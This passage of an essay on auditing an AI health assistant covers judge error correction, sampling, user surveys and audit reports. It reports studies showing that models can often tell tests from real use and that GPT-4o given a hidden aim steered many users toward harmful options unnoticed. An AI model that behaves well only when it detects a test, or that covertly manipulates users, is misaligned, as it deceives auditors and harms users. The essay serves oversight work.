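Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty about both the judge and the sample.

That uncertainty is large. If the false-alarm rate were really 4% instead of 3%, the same 464 flags would imply a true rate of 0.8%, and if it were 2% they would imply 3.2%. The catch rate matters much less here, since lowering it from 85% to 75% only raises the estimate to 2.3%. An operator with a limited budget should therefore use most of its human labels on acceptable replies. With 1,100 labelled acceptable replies and 100 labelled violations, the method of Lee and colleagues gives an interval from about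 0.6% to 3.3%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge can barely tell the two kinds of reply apart. This happens because the operator is then dividing by a number close to zero.

The 100 violations are hard to collect. If people look only at replies the judge has flagged, they will never find the ones it misses, and its catch rate will look perfect. If they write violations themselves, they will probably write obvious ones like reply F. Reading random unflagged replies avoids both problems but is slow, since in this example only about one in 320 is a violation. A mixture of these methods is probably best, as long as the operator reports how it collected the violations.

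### No violations in 300 tests

An operator may report that it ran 300 tests and found no violations. If the true violation rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So 300 clean tests rule out rates above about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. A rate just under 1% would still be possible, and for an assistant that gives a million replies a week, that would mean nearly 10,000 violations a week. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean tests.

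Even this assumes that someone would notice every violation. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge for customer-service agents that found only about a fifth of the faults. If a judge like that flagged nothing in 300 tests, the violation rate could still be 5%. The tests must also differ from one another, because 300 rewordings of the question about the cough mostly measure how the assistant answers that one question.

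### Sampling real conversations

Tests cover only the situations the auditor thought of, so the operator should also check a random sample of real conversations. User complaints are not a substitute for this sample, because they may not reflect how often the assistant breaks the rule. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between user reports and the measured amount of rule-breaking content.

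Most health conversations involve no relatives, so a random sample would waste much of the reviewers' time. Pinterest handles this by sampling riskier items more often and then correcting for it in the calculation. An operator could sample conversations five times as often if the assistant has a family note for that user, and count each of them one-fifth as much in the final rate. If the rate jumps, people should look at the flagged replies before announcing that the assistant has got worse, because the judge may have changed instead.

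These conversations contain very private information, so users should know that reviewers may read a sample and should be able to opt out. The software can label the sample first, inside the operator's own system, so that people see only a small part of it, with the names removed. Replacing "Ana" with "Child 1" throughout a user's conversations lets reviewers see repeated mentions of the same child, which deleting the name would hide. Reviewers also rarely need to know the town, the employer or the exact age. Somebody should check the edited text by hand, since a rare illness or an unusual family can identify a person without any names.

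### Models that recognise a test

Checking real conversations also helps because models can often distinguish tests from real use, a problem that better test-writing can't fully solve. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. Given one of each, a model would pick out the test between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Newer models were generally better at it. The benchmark measures whether models can identify tests when asked, not whether they behave better during tests. But an assistant that avoids guilt trips only when it detects a test could pass an audit made up entirely of tests.

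In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models that were told they were talking to a real user still put the probability of a test at between 15% and 55%. Writing test messages the way real users write may lower that estimate. For example, "cough back again, 3 wks now. is it the cigs" sounds more like a real user than "I am a 46-year-old male smoker with one daughter", which reads like an exam question.

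The better check is to compare similar situations in tests and in real use. If the assistant breaks the rule in 0.2% of tests about smokers with children but in 2% of real conversations with such smokers, either it behaves differently when tested or the tests leave out something that users do. Reading the violations from real conversations will often show which explanation is right.

### Would users notice?

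An experiment with 233 people suggests that many users wouldn't know if an assistant had manipulated them, so asking them probably can't replace much of this checking. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had participants discuss invented dilemmas with one of three versions of GPT-4o. One was neutral, one had a hidden aim of steering them towards a particular harmful option, and one had the same aim plus a list of psychological tactics.

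In emotional dilemmas, such as a quarrel with a close friend, people moved to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases when the assistant had only a hidden aim, 41.5% when it also had the tactics, and 12.8% when it was neutral. But 86.4% of the hidden-aim group found the assistant helpful, almost the same as in the neutral group (87.1%). In their comments, 8.1% of the hidden-aim group, 9.7% of the tactics group and 2.5% of the neutral group mentioned a possible ulterior motive, but these differences could be due to chance. People were more suspicious about purchases, where 13.2% of the hidden-aim group and 28.9% of the tactics group mentioned such a motive, and nobody in the neutral group did. The researchers didn't ask about motives, so more people may have had doubts than wrote them down.

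The DeepMind participants did little better. Akbulut and colleagues asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the chatbot's main priority was to help them make the best decision for themselves. In the policy chats, the model told to manipulate scored 3.5 and the model with only a hidden goal scored 3.6. In the health chats, the model told to manipulate scored slightly higher than the other.

Good ratings therefore don't prove that an assistant follows the rule, but users can still report pressure they felt. A father who gets reply E will probably notice the pressure. About a week later, the operator could ask a sample of users whether they felt pressured, whether they would want a message like that again, and whether they knew why the assistant had sent it. The survey shouldn't quote the message unless the user asks to see it, because quoting it would remind the father of Ana again. It should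 include people who have stopped using the app, since those who hated the message may have left. Users who were in crisis shouldn't get the survey. Trained reviewers should read a sample of their conversations instead.

To look for hidden influence, the operator can tell half of the sample how it chose the message before asking the same questions. If most users would want the message again only when they don't know that the app had tried ten versions on other people, the message fails the test of openness. Individual answers will be unreliable, so the operator should look at the pattern across many users. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their comparisons after three days, they favoured the same answer only 68% of the time.

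### Who should audit, and what to publish

The operator should run the tests itself before every release and whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the memory feature. The staff who do this shouldn't report to whoever is responsible for subscriptions. The company that makes the model can test for a general tendency to use guilt but can't foresee every operator's instructions.

An outside auditor should repeat part of the work at least once a year, and more often if the operator is an insurer, an employer or a company that sells a treatment. The auditor needs the confidential instructions, the consent records and a random sample that the operator didn't pick. It should have its own judge and its own human reviewers, including some people who smoke or live with the illness in question. The operator may remove personal data and security details from the report but shouldn't be able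 to stop its publication. Since the operator will usually be paying, the contract should set a fee in advance that doesn't depend on what the auditor finds.

The published report should let a reader redo the main calculation. For the assistant in the example, with invented results for the memory tests and the survey, it might include:

| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| Flagged rate | 4.6% of 10,000 randomly chosen replies |
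| Corrected rate | 2.0% (95% interval 0.6% to 3.3%) |
| Quality of the judge | Catches 85% of violations and wrongly flags 3% of other replies; people labelled 1,200 replies to check this |
| Memory tests | Violations in 3% of replies with family facts and 0.5% without |
| Missed duties | Left out a warning or a requested reminder in 4% of the tests that called for one |
| User survey | 11% felt pressured; 38% of those asked replied |

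The report should also give the text of the rule, the dates, the model version and how human reviewers chose the replies they labelled. An average can hide a serious problem in a small group, so the report should give separate results for teenagers and for conversations with signs of suicidal thoughts or abuse. One reply like E to a suicidal father matters more than dozens of unnecessary mentions of football. Before seeing any results, the operator should decide which violations would make it withdraw a release.

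The report can describe the kinds of test without publishing every test conversation. Published conversations may end up in the next model's training data. That model could then learn the right answers to those questions and still say E to a man who words his question differently.
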